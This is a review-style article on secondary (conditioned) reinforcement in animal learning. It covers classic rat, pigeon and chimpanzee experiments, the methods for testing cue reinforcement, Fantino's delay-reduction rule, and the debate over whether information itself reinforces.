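# Secondary reinforcement: how learned cues come to reinforce actions and support means-end behaviour

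## What secondary reinforcement is

Secondary reinforcement occurs when an event strengthens an action because that event was previously paired with food, water or some other reward. The event might be a sound, a light or a token, and it had no such effect before the pairing. Psychologists developed the idea between the 1920s and the 1940s, working mostly with dogs and rats. It helped them explain how animals learn sequences of actions whose early steps bring no food.

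The standard case is a hungry rat in a box with a food dispenser. The dispenser makes a noise each time it drops a pellet, and within about ten deliveries the rat runs to the food tray as soon as it hears the noise. Later the experimenter empties the dispenser and connects it to a lever. The rat has never got anything by pressing a lever, and pressing this one produces only the noise. The rat still presses it, and keeps pressing for some time before it stops. Skinner (1938) reported this result in *The Behavior of Organisms*. Later writers usually call the noise a click.

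### The basic terms

*Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* defines a reinforcer as an event that changes how often an animal makes a response when the event depends on that response. This definition covers only effects on behaviour and leaves open whether the animal enjoys or wants the event. Much of the argument about secondary reinforcement is about that question.

Food is a primary reinforcer because a hungry rat needs no training before food can strengthen its actions. Water and sexual partners are also primary reinforcers. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, adds company and novelty, since very young children seek both even when they bring no further benefit. The dispenser's noise is a secondary reinforcer. Bell and McDevitt (2014), in *Conditioned Reinforcement*, give the traditional criterion for secondary reinforcers, which is that presenting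 the cue immediately after a response makes that response more likely in future.

The rat in the box learns in two ways. The first is Pavlovian conditioning. While the dispenser is delivering pellets, food arrives whatever the rat does, and the rat learns that the noise predicts food. In the textbook example, a dog salivates to a metronome that has preceded its meals. The second is instrumental conditioning. Once the lever is working, what happens depends on the rat's behaviour, and the rat presses more often because of what pressing produces. Secondary reinforcement needs both, since the noise gains its power to reinforce through Pavlovian conditioning and then strengthens an instrumental response.

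Learned responses fade when the reward stops coming, which psychologists call extinction. Skinner let four rats earn food with about a hundred presses each and disconnected the dispenser the next day. The rats pressed fast at first, then in bursts and lulls, and by the end of an hour had slowed to roughly their rate before training. But one of them, tested again two days later, started at many times its final rate, so extinction had not simply erased the learning. Secondary reinforcers fade in the same way. Each time the noise comes without food, it loses some of its power, so an experimenter who wants to show the effect with no food present has to do so before it fades.

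A cue can also gain power from another cue. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes an experiment by Pavlov's colleague Frolov on a dog that already salivated to a metronome. Frolov showed the dog a black square for ten seconds, waited fifteen seconds and then sounded the metronome for thirty, giving no food. The square had produced no saliva before the experiment, but at the tenth showing the dog produced five and a half drops before the metronome began. This is second-order conditioning, because the square had been paired only with the metronome, which had itself been paired with food.

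Pavlov could not get much further than that. With food, he failed to make a third cue work by pairing it with the second. With electric shock to a dog's paw, his laboratory obtained a third-order response but never a fourth. These failures are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem against explaining long sequences of actions by cues that gain their power from one another. On Frolov's trials no food followed the metronome, so its own link with food was weakening while the dog learned about the square. An animal that finishes a sequence and eats at the end presumably renews every link each time.

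Later experiments by Robert Rescorla, which Rigoli reviews, showed that the Pavlovian effect is real, though Skinner had doubted it. Animals first learned that a visual cue meant food and then came to respond to a tone that had only ever preceded the visual cue. Skinner had argued that a cue that regularly comes before an unrewarded metronome should come to signal that no food was coming.

### Why something nearer than food must reinforce

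To get a pellet, the rat has to rise up, touch the lever, press it, go to the tray and take the food. Only the last of these actions puts food in its mouth. Reinforcement weakens with delay, so food alone should strengthen the visit to the tray a lot, the press less, and the rising up hardly at all. Most useful things an animal does, such as digging, stalking and travelling to a feeding ground, also come well before the meal.

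Skinner estimated that delaying a reward by only two seconds can remove a third of its effect. His evidence was patchy. When he delayed the food by one to four seconds for a group of eight rats, nearly all of them learned to press about as quickly as rats fed immediately. Clark Hull, a Yale psychologist who tried to derive behaviour from numbered postulates, supposed in his 1943 book *Principles of Behavior* that an action leaves a fading trace in the animal. A reward can strengthen the action while the trace lasts, and the trace is gone after thirty or forty seconds. To explain how animals can still learn across longer gaps, Hull proposed that cues near the goal become reinforcing first, followed by progressively earlier cues, until a reinforcer closely follows even the early actions. The evidence fitted this reasonably well, since delay impaired learning less when the same stimuli regularly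 filled the waiting time.

In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, completed in 1949, Hull states that a neutral stimulus that occurs "repeatedly and consistently" close to a reinforcing state of affairs, "whether primary or secondary", becomes a reinforcer itself. Because the reinforcing state can be secondary, reinforcement can extend back from the goal to earlier actions. The noise goes with food, so it can reinforce pressing the lever. The feel of the lever under the paw goes with the noise, so it can reinforce rising up to the lever. The definition sets no limit on how many times this can repeat, although experiments might reveal one.

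A cue with an established link to food can make learning very fast. Skinner taught 78 rats to go to the food tray when they heard the dispenser, then gave them a lever that produced the noise and food together. Three rats hardly ever touched the lever and did not learn. Of the other 75, 20 went from occasional presses to nearly full speed after a single reinforced press. According to Skinner, rats without the earlier training rarely learn from one press, because the food comes too long after the action.

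Animal trainers have the same difficulty with timing. A rider who wants to reward a horse for moving from walk to trot cannot hand over food at that moment. *Incorporating a Behavioral Medicine Approach in the Multi-Modal Management of Chronic Equine Gastric Ulcer Syndrome*, a 2025 commentary on treating horses, recommends a click or a word such as "good" at the right instant, with food straight afterwards. It also advises trainers always to follow the cue with food, which makes sense because extinction weakens a cue that is no longer followed by food.

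### Two names and three psychologists

"Secondary reinforcer" and "conditioned reinforcer" mean the same thing. *What's in a Click?*, a review of animal-training studies, traces "conditioned" back to Pavlov's conditioned reflexes. A trainer makes a click into a reinforcer in much the way that Pavlov made a metronome into a signal for food. Hull used "secondary", which distinguishes these reinforcers from primary ones such as food. Most recent papers use "conditioned".

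Pavlov and Hull used "secondary" differently, which can confuse readers of the older literature. Pavlov called the metronome a primary conditioned stimulus because he had paired it directly with food, and only the black square was secondary. In Hull's usage food comes first, so the metronome is already secondary.

In Pavlov's experiments, the metronome sounded regardless of what the dogs did. Skinner extended the work from cues that elicit a response to cues that reinforce one. He distinguished Pavlov's secondary conditioning from his own version, in which the animal adds a new action to the start of a sequence and receives only the cue for doing so. The idea soon spread to animal training. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* traces the "clicker training" that Karen Pryor made popular with dog owners back to Skinner's clicking sound, through later writing by Skinner and the animal trainers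 Keller and Marian Breland.

Skinner and Hull agreed that cues can reinforce behaviour but disagreed about whether a theory of behaviour also needs internal states. For Hull, a primary reinforcer works by reducing the internal signals of a need, such as hunger, and a secondary reinforcer derives its role from a primary one. In a preface he added in 1966, Skinner complained that Hull and a third psychologist, Edward Tolman, had become preoccupied with internal states, when the history of stimuli, responses, rewards and deprivation was enough. He also wrote there that instrumental behaviour "is essentially the field of purpose". On this view, a rat that seems to press *in order to* get food presses because of what followed its past presses.

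### Stored value and planning

Tolman thought that rats learn what leads to what. The best-known early evidence came from H. C. Blodgett in 1929. Blodgett let one group of rats explore a maze without food, and they seemed to learn little. When he put food in the goal box, they quickly caught up with rats that had found food there from the start. They had evidently learned something about the layout before they were rewarded, which is hard to explain if all learning depends on reinforcement.

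Current theories treat both ideas as ways of choosing an action. One is planning, in which the animal uses a model of the world to work out an action's expected consequences. Rigoli gives the example of someone in a kitchen who believes that opening the fridge has a 0.9 probability of leading to a chocolate bar. For this person, the chocolate has a value of 10 and the fridge has a value of zero. By thinking about the chocolate, the person works out that opening the fridge has a value of 0.9 × 10, or 9. If the chocolate stops being attractive, the value of opening the fridge drops at once.

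The other way is to use a stored value, also called a cached value. Past experience has attached a number to the fridge, or to opening it, and the person acts on that number without working out what will follow. This is quicker and takes less effort, but it is slower to correct because the number changes only with new experience. Researchers call learning model-free if it relies on stored values alone, and model-based if it uses a model of what leads to what.

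The rat may press the lever because it expects the noise to bring food. In that case it is planning, but its expectation is wrong, since the dispenser is empty. Or it may press because the noise has a stored value, without any thought of food. Watching the rat press cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers use devaluation. They make the food unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating, and then see whether it still works for the noise.

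Skinner noticed that his twenty fastest rats, which changed their behaviour after one successful press and then repeated it readily, met the usual description of "insight". Wolfgang Köhler, who was famous for studying problem-solving in apes, had insisted that insight requires more than an action and a reward that happen close together. Skinner's rats had little else to go on, apart from a noise whose meaning they already knew. Even very sudden learning therefore doesn't show that an animal worked out a solution in its head, because it may have learned quickly with the help of a cue it already knew.

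### Wanting the means and wanting the end

Philosophers draw a related distinction between two kinds of desire. An intrinsic desire is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something as a means. For example, a person who wants a bus ticket usually wants it only in order to travel, and no longer wants it if the trip is cancelled. "Instrumental" has a different meaning in "instrumental conditioning", which is a kind of learning through which an animal could acquire an intrinsic desire. Rigoli expresses the contrast between ends and means numerically. Something is an end if it has a positive or negative value of its own when a person weighs up outcomes, whereas a mere means, like the fridge, has a value of zero, however useful it is.

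The two distinctions are separate, because something can have a stored value without being wanted for itself. A chess player may have learned to score positions at a glance, and may choose moves by the score without calculating how the game would go on. The scores are stored values, but the player cares about them only because they help predict who will win. Rigoli does argue that a cue's stored value can become part of what an animal seeks. He concedes that a critic could reject this step by definition, since stored values and basic rewards are different things in the theory.

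A recurring question is whether the rat that presses for the noise has come to want the noise for itself or still wants it only as a route to food. This is hard to tell from behaviour. People, for example, work for money and hoard it whether they love it or merely expect to need it.

Such acquired wants may also let an animal act without working out the steps, and Rigoli thinks this may be why they evolved. Planning every move in a game of chess means comparing more possibilities than any brain can handle, and hunting was probably no simpler. If a certain thing leads to reward in most situations, an animal can pursue it without that calculation, much as a computer program can break a large problem into subgoals and aim at one at a time. This kind of shortcut can work whether or not anyone values the thing for itself, as when learned scores spare a chess player a great deal of calculation.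 But the shortcut has to be learned from experience. The rat works for the noise because it has heard that noise before getting food, and it would have no such reason to press for a sound it had never heard.

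## How experiments show that a cue can reinforce an action

Skinner tested the empty dispenser on four rats that had each heard the noise together with food sixty times. They made roughly as many presses as rats make in extinction after a comparable amount of training with food, but they did not start as fast. Fifty years later, in *Recent Issues*, Skinner wrote that he had made the noise reinforcing "unwittingly".

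All four rats had the same history, so the experiment had no control rats for which the noise was unrelated to food. Rats sometimes press levers anyway. They may also like making a noise, or the sound of the dispenser may excite a hungry rat so that it bumps into more things, including the lever. Later experimenters worked hard to rule out these possibilities.

### Pressing on after the food stops

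The other early method starts with an action that the animal already knows. In 1938 Bugelski trained rats to press a bar for food that came with a click, and then stopped the food. The rats kept pressing for longer when each press still made the click than when it produced nothing. *Principles of Psychology* (Keller and Schoenfeld, 1950), a textbook that gathered much of the early evidence, describes several similar results. If the experimenter reconnects the empty food dispenser when a rat has nearly stopped pressing, the returning noise sets off a burst of presses. Rats in a maze keep running for longer if they find food behind wire mesh at the end, where they can see it but not eat it, than if they find no food.

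Notterman did a more careful version in 1950. His rats ran along a runway, and a light accompanied the food at the end. He then gave them 94 runs with neither light nor food, and brought the light back for the next eleven. The rats sped up again, although there was still no food. His control animals showed that the light had this effect because it had accompanied food, not simply because something at the end of the runway had changed.

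Experiments with chimpanzees used tokens, which differ from clicks and lights because the animal has to do something with them. Wolfe (1936) taught chimpanzees to put poker chips and brass discs into a vending machine that gave them a grape each time. He then introduced a second machine, with a lever that delivered only discs. The chimpanzees quickly learned to work the lever, and they kept using it for a considerable time even when they had to wait before they could exchange the discs. They would save twenty or thirty discs, although discs they could exchange at once were a somewhat stronger incentive.

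The chimpanzees also learned what different tokens were worth. They preferred blue tokens, which bought two grapes, to white ones, which bought one, and white ones to brass ones, which by then bought nothing. They chose black tokens, which bought food, when they were hungry, and yellow tokens, which bought water, when they were thirsty. Light-blue tokens bought a return to the living quarters or some play with the experimenter. One chimpanzee twice used these tokens, apparently to try to leave, once when a white rat appeared in the room and once when a photographer did.

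Cowles (1937) confirmed many of these observations and tested whether chimpanzees could learn new discriminations with tokens as the immediate reward. The chimpanzees had to learn which of several colours, patterns or sizes was correct, and a correct choice earned only a token. They mastered the problems, then carried their tokens to another room and exchanged them for raisins. This is good evidence that a token can reinforce a correct choice, since nothing else followed the choice closely enough to do so. Because the chimpanzees did eventually get raisins, the token studies show that a cue can reinforce an action when food is delayed, but they leave open how long it would keep doing so if the tokens could no longer be exchanged.

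### Why extinction tests are weak

Bugelski's rats may have pressed for longer because the click reinforced pressing, but two other explanations would account for the result even if the click had no reinforcing power.

One explanation is that the test with the click is more like training, when pressing the lever made a click and brought food. If the experimenter removes the click as well as the food, pressing produces neither, and the rat has a much clearer sign that it no longer works. A rat that still hears the click may therefore keep pressing simply because it takes longer to detect the change.

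The other is prompting, in which the click causes the next press without having strengthened the one before. In training, the click sent the rat to the food tray, and after eating the rat went back to the lever. A click during extinction may set off the same routine and so bring the rat back to the lever.

An experiment by Dinsmoor in 1950, which Keller and Schoenfeld describe, shows how serious the problem of prompting is. Several groups of rats learned to press a bar for food, with a light or its absence signalling when a press would produce it. The food then stopped. For one group, the cue for food now came before a press, as a prompt, and for another it came only after a press, as a consequence. If the cue worked by reinforcing, this difference in timing should have mattered, but both groups pressed equally often. Dinsmoor then swapped the two arrangements and still found no difference.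 He tentatively concluded that a cue gains and loses its power to prompt and its power to reinforce together. That may be right, but the result also fits the view that the cue was only ever a prompt, and an extinction test of this kind cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Testing with an action the animal has never performed

The new-response test avoids both problems by using a new action. The animal first learns that the cue predicts food, without having to do anything in particular. Later it gets a lever for the first time, and pressing the lever produces the cue but no food. The animal has never pressed a lever for food, so it has no old habit of pressing. Its pressing therefore can't be explained by the test's resemblance to training or by a failure to notice that the food has stopped.

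Prompting cannot explain why the new action becomes more frequent, because the cue prompts a different action. Keller and Schoenfeld illustrate this with a rat that has learned to go to the food tray when it sees a light. Suppose the light comes on *after* each press of a new bar. The rat would press more often. If the experimenter could instead make the light come on just *before* the rat happened to press, the rat would go to the tray more often but would not press more often. The cue must therefore follow the new action to strengthen it. Skinner used the same logic much later in *Upon Further Reflection*, where he chose an experiment because a reinforcer's role is easier to see while behaviour is taking shape than while it is continuing. His 1938 test already had the right form, though it lacked some controls.

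Mazes offer another way to test a new response. In 1929 Williams trained rats daily to go through a white compartment to reach food. She then put them in a maze with fourteen junctions and only the white compartment at the end. The rats learned the maze. Saltzman reported a similar result in 1949. A maze has an advantage over a lever because the rat can make wrong choices. Excitement might make a rat run faster, but it would not by itself teach the rat which way to turn. However, the end of a maze can be rewarding for other reasons. Keller and Schoenfeld mention that animals will learn a maze just to get back to their home cage, so experimenters need to compare the white compartment with one that has never been paired with food.

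A test of whether a cue can reinforce a new action must also use an action the animal has not already learned. *Function matters*, a review of research on clicker training, found only one study that had tested whether a clicker could train a new behaviour. The animals in that study had first learned to press a lever, and the "new" behaviour was pressing a flap, which the reviewers point out is the same movement. The animals may therefore have carried an old habit over to a new object without learning anything from the click.

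### Ruling out the cue's own appeal and general excitement

After a light has been paired with food, a rat may press a new lever to turn on the light simply because rats find lights mildly interesting. To rule this out, the experimenter needs a comparison group that gets the light and the food equally often, but not together. If these rats press for the light just as much, the pairing with food does not explain the pressing.

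Experimenters can give the comparison rats the light and the food either always apart or at random with respect to each other. If the two are always apart, the rats may learn that the light means *no* food and might then avoid it, which would make the trained rats look keener on the light than they are. Random presentation gives a fairer comparison because food is as likely without the light as with it, so the light doesn't predict whether food will come.

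Ruling out general excitement requires a different control. A cue for food may make a hungry animal more active, and an active animal in a small box will press a lever more often by accident. Experimenters therefore usually add a second lever that does nothing. An animal should favour the working lever if it presses because of what the lever produces, but should press both if it is merely restless. Experimenters can also present the cue to some animals during the test regardless of what those animals do, for example whenever another animal earns it. These animals are exposed to the same excitement, but their own presses do not produce the cue.

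A good experiment needs both a second lever and a comparison group for which the light was not paired with food. The second lever doesn't rule out the light's natural appeal, since a rat that likes lights will also prefer the lever that turns one on. Excitement could still explain a difference between the groups, because the light excites only the rats that have learned to expect food after it.

*The Establishment of Durable Resistance to Extinction* (Hallonquist, 1970) describes a 1958 experiment by Stein. The reward was a small electric current in the septal area, a region deep in the brain, which rats will work to receive. Stein first gave each rat two levers, one of which produced a tone, and recorded how often it pressed each before the tone had been paired with the current. He then removed the levers, paired the tone with the current 400 times, and put the levers back. The rats pressed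 the tone lever significantly more than before. The first measurement shows how attractive the tone was before the pairing, and the silent lever helps check whether the rats had just become more active.

Some of these experiments fail. In 1965 Mogenson used a design like Stein's but placed the electrodes in the hypothalamus, and did not get the effect. He suggested that the current there disrupted the rats' learning about the cue. Schoenfeld, Antonitis and Bersh had a failure with ordinary food in 1950. They turned on a light for one second while each rat was already eating a pellet, and did this a hundred times. When pressing a bar later produced the light, it had no detectable power to reinforce pressing. Neither the light's own appeal nor its presence at mealtimes was enough to teach the rats to press, so the success of the method depends a lot on the timing of the cue.

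### A modern version of the test

*The amygdala*, a review of that brain region by Fernando, Murray and Milton (2013), includes the second lever in its definition of the new-response test. The details vary between laboratories. *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections* (Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar, 2011) describes a typical procedure with thirsty rats, which could drink for only two hours a day.

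Training took ten days, with one session a day. Each rat sat in a box where a light and a tone accompanied each delivery of 0.1 ml of water to a small receptacle. The box's two levers stayed hidden in the wall throughout training, so the rats could not form a habit of pressing them. In the forty-minute test, both levers appeared for the first time and no more water came. Pressing one lever could turn on the light and tone for five seconds, while pressing the other did nothing. The working lever followed a random-ratio 2 schedule, so every second press produced the cue on average, but the rat could not tell which presses would. The measure was how much more the rat pressed the working lever than the other one.

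Samaha and colleagues ran this version to address a flaw in their main experiments, which used cocaine. In those experiments, rats poked their noses into a port to receive cocaine through a tube into a vein, and a light came on with every dose. The rats were then tested on whether they would press a lever for the light alone. This was a new action, since pressing a lever is a different movement from nose-poking. But the lever that did nothing had been in the box all along, while the lever that turned on the light was new, and rats are curious about new things. Making both levers new removes that difference.

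The light in the cocaine experiments was also directly above the working lever. Animals often approach a cue for reward, which Fernando and colleagues treat as a separate effect from reinforcement. A rat drawn to the light would spend more time beside the working lever and might press it more for that reason alone. A sound from somewhere else would test reinforcement better because it would not draw the rat to the lever.

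The rats pressed the working lever more than the other lever after 24 sessions with cocaine and the light, but not after three. A simple liking for lights or new levers would not predict this delay. The result was the same whether each dose was delivered over five seconds or ninety.

### How strong the effect is and how long it lasts

The effect is usually modest, but its size is hard to express as a single number because the count of presses depends on how the experimenter sets up the test. Samaha and colleagues, for instance, shortened the cue from five seconds to one in a later experiment because they hoped to get more presses from their rats. A rat that presses twice as often in one laboratory as in another does not necessarily value the cue twice as much. The difference between the two levers within one test is more informative. Skinner's comparison with ordinary extinction also gives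 a rough sense of scale. A cue can build up about as much pressing as would continue without food after a similar amount of food training, but at a lower speed. The effect is stronger in some tasks, and Bell and McDevitt report experiments by Williams and Dunn in which conditioned reinforcers could take the place of primary ones while animals learned to tell stimuli apart.

Without food the effect soon fades. In a continuous test, a rat often stops pressing within an hour, though it may keep going longer if the experimenter splits the hour into several short sessions. The cocaine-trained rats took their first test the day after their last dose, a second about ten days later and a third at thirty days. Their preference for the working lever shrank and was gone by day thirty. Both the passing of time and the tests themselves may have contributed, since the rats saw the light without cocaine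 in every test. But they had not forgotten what the light meant. When Samaha and colleagues gave them amphetamine a few days later, the rats pressed more on the working lever but not on the other one.

This fading makes it hard to use secondary reinforcement to explain behaviour that goes on for months. Zimmerman offered a remedy in 1957, in which food follows the cue only some of the time during training, and only some presses produce the cue during the test. Hallonquist explains that this slows extinction because the animal makes many presses for each cue that isn't followed by food. Training with occasional food probably also helps because an animal that has often met the cue without food has less reason to conclude during the test that the food has stopped for good.

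A 1966 experiment by Knott and Clayton, cited by Hallonquist, gives some independent support for the first half of the remedy. It again used a tone and stimulation of the septal area. Rats preferred the lever that produced the tone whether the current had followed the tone every time or only half the time, but the preference was stronger in the half-time group. A control group heard the tone but never received current.

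Zimmerman's later work is less well supported. In a 1959 version of his method, pressing a bar sounded a buzzer and let the rat into a runway. Wike and Platt, in *Reinforcement schedules and bar pressing*, varied the parts of this method one by one. It made no significant difference whether the rats had received food every time or only sometimes, or whether they got the buzzer every time or only sometimes. Omitting the buzzer entirely also made no significant difference, as long as pressing still let them into the runway. A null result can come from too small an experiment, but this one suggests that the rats may have been pressing to get into the runway. It counts against the 1959 evidence more than against the idea of intermittent pairing.

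Experimenters can instead keep delivering the primary reward while they test the cue. In *Concurrent Schedules of Primary and Conditioned Reinforcement in Rats*, Zimmerman (1969) had rats work for water, with a three-second stimulus before each delivery, and then let responses also produce the stimulus on a separate, concurrent schedule. The stimulus kept its link with water because water still followed it on the original schedule. Fernando and colleagues describe another widely used arrangement, the second-order schedule, in which a certain number of responses earns the cue and a certain number of cues earns the reward. These methods can keep an animal working for a long time, but they bring back the old difficulty that the animal might be working for the reward and ignoring the cue.

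Experimenters can test whether a cue reinforces an action by letting an animal choose between two actions that earn equal reward. *Conditioned reinforcement and choice*, a 1978 report of three experiments, took this approach with rats and two levers. Pressing either lever turned on a light, and during half of the light periods the rat could get water by pressing a key with its nose. One lever produced a sound only in the periods with water, while the other produced a different sound only in the periods without it. Both levers therefore led to the same amount of water, and both sounds were equally informative about whether water was available. The rats preferred the lever whose sound went with water, and they also pressed it faster when they had no choice. The preference survived when the experimenters later removed one of the two sounds. But rats that started with only one sound never developed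 the preference, so in this experiment the cue seems to have needed a contrasting signal to become attractive.

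## What determines how reinforcing a cue becomes

How reinforcing a cue becomes depends on its pairing with a reward, on what the animal already knows when the cue arrives, and on how long the animal would otherwise expect to wait for food. Hull expected repeated pairing to be enough, but the light that Schoenfeld, Antonitis and Bersh showed to rats as they ate did not become a reinforcer. Textbooks for behaviour analysts, who use conditioning in clinics and schools, still mostly describe Pavlovian conditioning as the pairing of events close together in time. Lewon and Domjan (2026) call this view "overly simplistic" in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*.

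### Cues that add nothing new

Egger and Miller (1962) gave rats two cues before each delivery of food. The first cue came on, the second joined it half a second later, and both stayed on until the food was due. When the rats later pressed a bar that produced only one of the cues, they pressed more for the first than for the second. By Hull's rule, the second should have been at least as good a reinforcer, because the two cues accompanied food equally often and the second began slightly closer in time to it. But the rats could already tell from the first cue that food was coming.

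Another group of rats had the same pairings, but the first cue also came on alone at other times, without food. Because the first cue was unreliable, these rats could predict food better when the second cue joined it. The second cue reinforced pressing better in this group than in the other, although it had been paired with food equally often in both.

Hancock (1982), in *Tests of the conditioned reinforcement value of sequential stimuli in pigeons*, objected to experiments that compare the first cue with the second. The first cue always starts by itself in training, so testing it alone resembles training. The animal has never met the second cue alone, so it may work less for that cue in the test simply because the cue seems unfamiliar. This objection is good, but it applies less to the comparison between Egger and Miller's two groups, because neither group had met the second cue alone in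 training.

Seger and Scheuer (1977), in *The informational properties of S1, S2, and the S1-S2 sequence*, tried the same idea with electric shock, measuring how much each cue disrupted an animal's other behaviour. During training, the second, redundant cue disrupted behaviour more than the first. When they presented the second cue alone or put it first, it had very little effect, while the first cue kept its effect. The second cue apparently worked only because it followed the first, although Hancock's objection applies here too.

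Egger and Miller also proposed that a redundant cue gains no reinforcing power at all. Finding that one cue works better than another does not establish this much stronger claim. In 1963 they qualified it, suggesting that one cue can make another redundant only if the two come at similar intervals before the reward. This seems right. A warning a minute before food leaves a rat unsure of exactly when the food will come, so the rat can still learn something from a click one second before it.

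### How much sooner food will come

In 1969 Edmund Fantino proposed that a cue reinforces to the extent that it signals a reduction in the wait for food. He tested this with a procedure called concurrent chains. A pigeon faces two lit keys and can peck either. At unpredictable times, a peck changes the colour of the pecked key and turns off the other. The bird then keeps pecking that key until food arrives. How it divides its pecks between the keys before the colour changes shows which of the two new colours it prefers to produce.

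Suppose that food comes tA seconds after the colour for option A appears and tB seconds after the colour for option B. T is the average time to food from the start of the choice phase. Fantino's rule for the share of choices that go to A is:

(T − tA) / ((T − tA) + (T − tB))

Each bracket is the waiting time that a cue removes. If tA is 30 seconds, tB is 90 seconds and T is 120 seconds, cue A removes 90 seconds of waiting and cue B removes 30, so A's share is 90 / (90 + 30), or 0.75. If T rises to 360 seconds, the cues remove 330 and 270 seconds, and A's share drops to 330 / 600, or 0.55.

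The two cases differ in the length of the choice phase. The cues are the same, and food still comes a minute sooner after A than after B. If the bird reaches each colour equally often, the average wait after a colour appears is 60 seconds, so the choice phase must last about 60 seconds in the first case and 300 in the second. After 300 seconds of pecking, either colour means a much shorter wait for food.

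A simpler rule would compare only how quickly food follows each cue. Food comes three times as fast after A, so that rule also gives 0.75, but it does so whatever the length of the choice phase. The two rules therefore make different predictions when an experimenter lengthens the choice phase or makes it very short. With a choice phase of 10 seconds, T is 70 seconds and the appearance of cue B means that food is further away than average, so Fantino's rule predicts that the bird will always choose A.

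The original rule left out how easily the bird could reach each colour. If both colours led to food after the same delay, it predicted that the bird would choose them equally often, even when one was much harder to get. Squires and Fantino fixed this in 1971 by multiplying each bracket by the rate of food on that side. When the delays are equal, the brackets cancel out, and a side that yields food twice as often should get two thirds of the choices.

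The rule works better for pigeons than for people. Belke, Pierce and Powell (1989), in *Determinants of choice for pigeons and humans on concurrent-chains schedules of reinforcement*, repeated Fantino's experiment with four pigeons and four male students. The pigeons strongly preferred the side with the shorter wait after the colour changed. The equations did not predict the students' choices when the two choice phases had different lengths. Four students are too few to show why, but one possible reason is that people can count seconds and follow a plan, which pigeons probably can't do.

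Fantino's idea also explains why adding more cues does not make an option more attractive. *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* (2007), a review of experiments, finds that animals do not prefer the side that produces more cues and, if anything, prefer the side that produces fewer. If each cue were a small reward, they should prefer the side with more. The extra cues in those experiments came after the bird had already chosen and did not mean that food was any closer.

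But the formula is incomplete if it is applied only to the first cue after a choice. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes an experiment in which pigeons chose between two sequences of equal length. In one, a 15-second cue was followed by a 5-second cue and then food. In the other, the 5-second cue came first. Food was 20 seconds away after either choice, so the first cue in each sequence marked the same reduction in waiting time, yet the pigeons preferred the long-short sequence by two to one. They also pecked most at the short cue just before food. That cue seems to have made the whole sequence more attractive, even though it came after a longer one.

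A cue's value also depends on the alternatives that were available when the animal learned about it. In experiments by Belke and by Gibbon, which *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* reviews, a red key and a green key each gave pigeons food about every 40 seconds. During training, red was beside a key that gave food twice as often, and green was beside a key that gave food half as often. When the pigeons later had to choose between red and green in tests without food, they spent four times as long at green. The number of times each colour had been paired with food would not have predicted this preference. The pigeons may have learned to leave red and stay at green, rather than learning what each was worth.

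### News or good news

Egger and Miller explained their results by the information a cue gives, but the informative cue in their experiment always signalled food. L. B. Wyckoff's experiments in the early 1950s raised the question of whether animals would also work for a cue that signalled no food. His pigeons had a white key that switched unpredictably between rich periods, when pecking produced food every 30 seconds, and poor periods, when pecking produced nothing. Stepping on a pedal turned the key red in a rich period and green in a poor one, but did not affect the food. The pigeons readily learned to use the pedal. Psychologists call such behaviour an observing response.

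*Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* sets out two explanations for why the pigeons step. On the information account, uncertainty is unpleasant, so red and green both reinforce stepping because both end the uncertainty. On the value account, only red reinforces stepping, because it has been paired with food, while green should discourage stepping. The value account must therefore assume that red encourages stepping more strongly than green discourages it, since otherwise the pigeons would have no reason to step.

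Experimenters can separate the two accounts by removing one of the cues. A pigeon whose observing response can produce only the bad-news cue still learns just as much, because the cue's absence means that the period is rich. In several experiments in the 1970s, the bad-news cue alone did not keep pigeons observing.

Roper and Zentall tested the information account in another way in 1999, by changing how often food came. When the chance of food is 50%, a cue that shows whether food will come conveys one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no cue can convey on average. When the chance is 12.5% or 87.5%, the cue conveys about 0.54 bits. If information made cues reinforcing, pigeons should prefer informative cues equally at 12.5% and 87.5%, and most at 50%. But they chose the informative option 98% of the time when food was rare and 68% of the time when it was common. This fits the value account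 much better, since when food is rare, a cue for food is a bigger improvement on what the bird expected.

Derek Hendry's *Reinforcing Value of Information* defended the information account with an experiment on an adolescent female chimpanzee. She worked a switch that, for unpredictable half-minute periods, either delivered food about once in a hundred presses or delivered none. Pressing a second switch down turned on clicks, which were fast if food was available and slow if it was not, and pushing it up turned them off. She kept the clicks on almost continuously, and when Hendry moved the control to another switch, she began using that one within a single session. She often turned off the slow clicks, but never the fast ones.

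The chimpanzee turned off the slow clicks, which were bad news, and this seems to be evidence against the information account. Hendry replied that an animal, like a person, may work to learn something and still dislike hearing it. The chimpanzee usually turned the clicks on again immediately after turning off the slow ones. When Hendry limited the clicks to five seconds, the chimpanzee stopped turning off the slow ones but kept turning clicks on as before. Hendry's reply is reasonable, but the chimpanzee could not choose which clicks she got, so each press may have been an attempt to get the fast ones. She could also use the clicks to avoid wasting effort on the food switch, and she mostly stopped working it when the fast clicks ended.

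In another part of the experiment, food came after four two-minute steps, and the chimpanzee could produce tones that indicated which step she was on. She soon stopped producing them, and raising the reward from two pellets to ten did not change this. Hendry suspected that she could time the steps herself or hear the equipment switching over, which would have made the tones redundant, like Egger and Miller's second cue.

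The newer rat experiment in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* is harder to explain with a simple value account. Twenty-four rats chose between two levers, each of which led to food half the time after ten seconds. Only one lever signalled the result in advance. Eight rats heard one sound before food and another before no food, eight heard a sound only before food, and eight heard a sound only before no food. By the end, they chose the informative lever on 99.8%, 98.8% and 90% of trials respectively. The rats that heard a sound only before no food still came to prefer the informative lever, although they took longer to do so.

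Those rats may have learned that silence predicted food, since they put their heads into the food tray for about 1.8 seconds during a silence that preceded food but only 0.7 seconds during the sound for no food. Pressing the lever and hearing nothing could therefore have become a cue for food. Animals are generally slower to learn from the absence of a signal than from its presence, which would explain the delay. The experiment shows that rats do not need an audible cue for food, but it does not show that they work for information for its own sake.

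*Preconditioned cues have no value* gives better evidence that information about food isn't enough to make a cue reinforcing. Rats first learned that one neutral cue led to another, and only afterwards that the second cue led to food. A rat could infer from this that the first cue meant food, but the rats would not work for the first cue. When the experimenters reversed the order, linking the second cue with food before pairing the two cues, the first cue did reinforce pressing. This difference is hard to explain if animals simply work for anything that helps them predict food.

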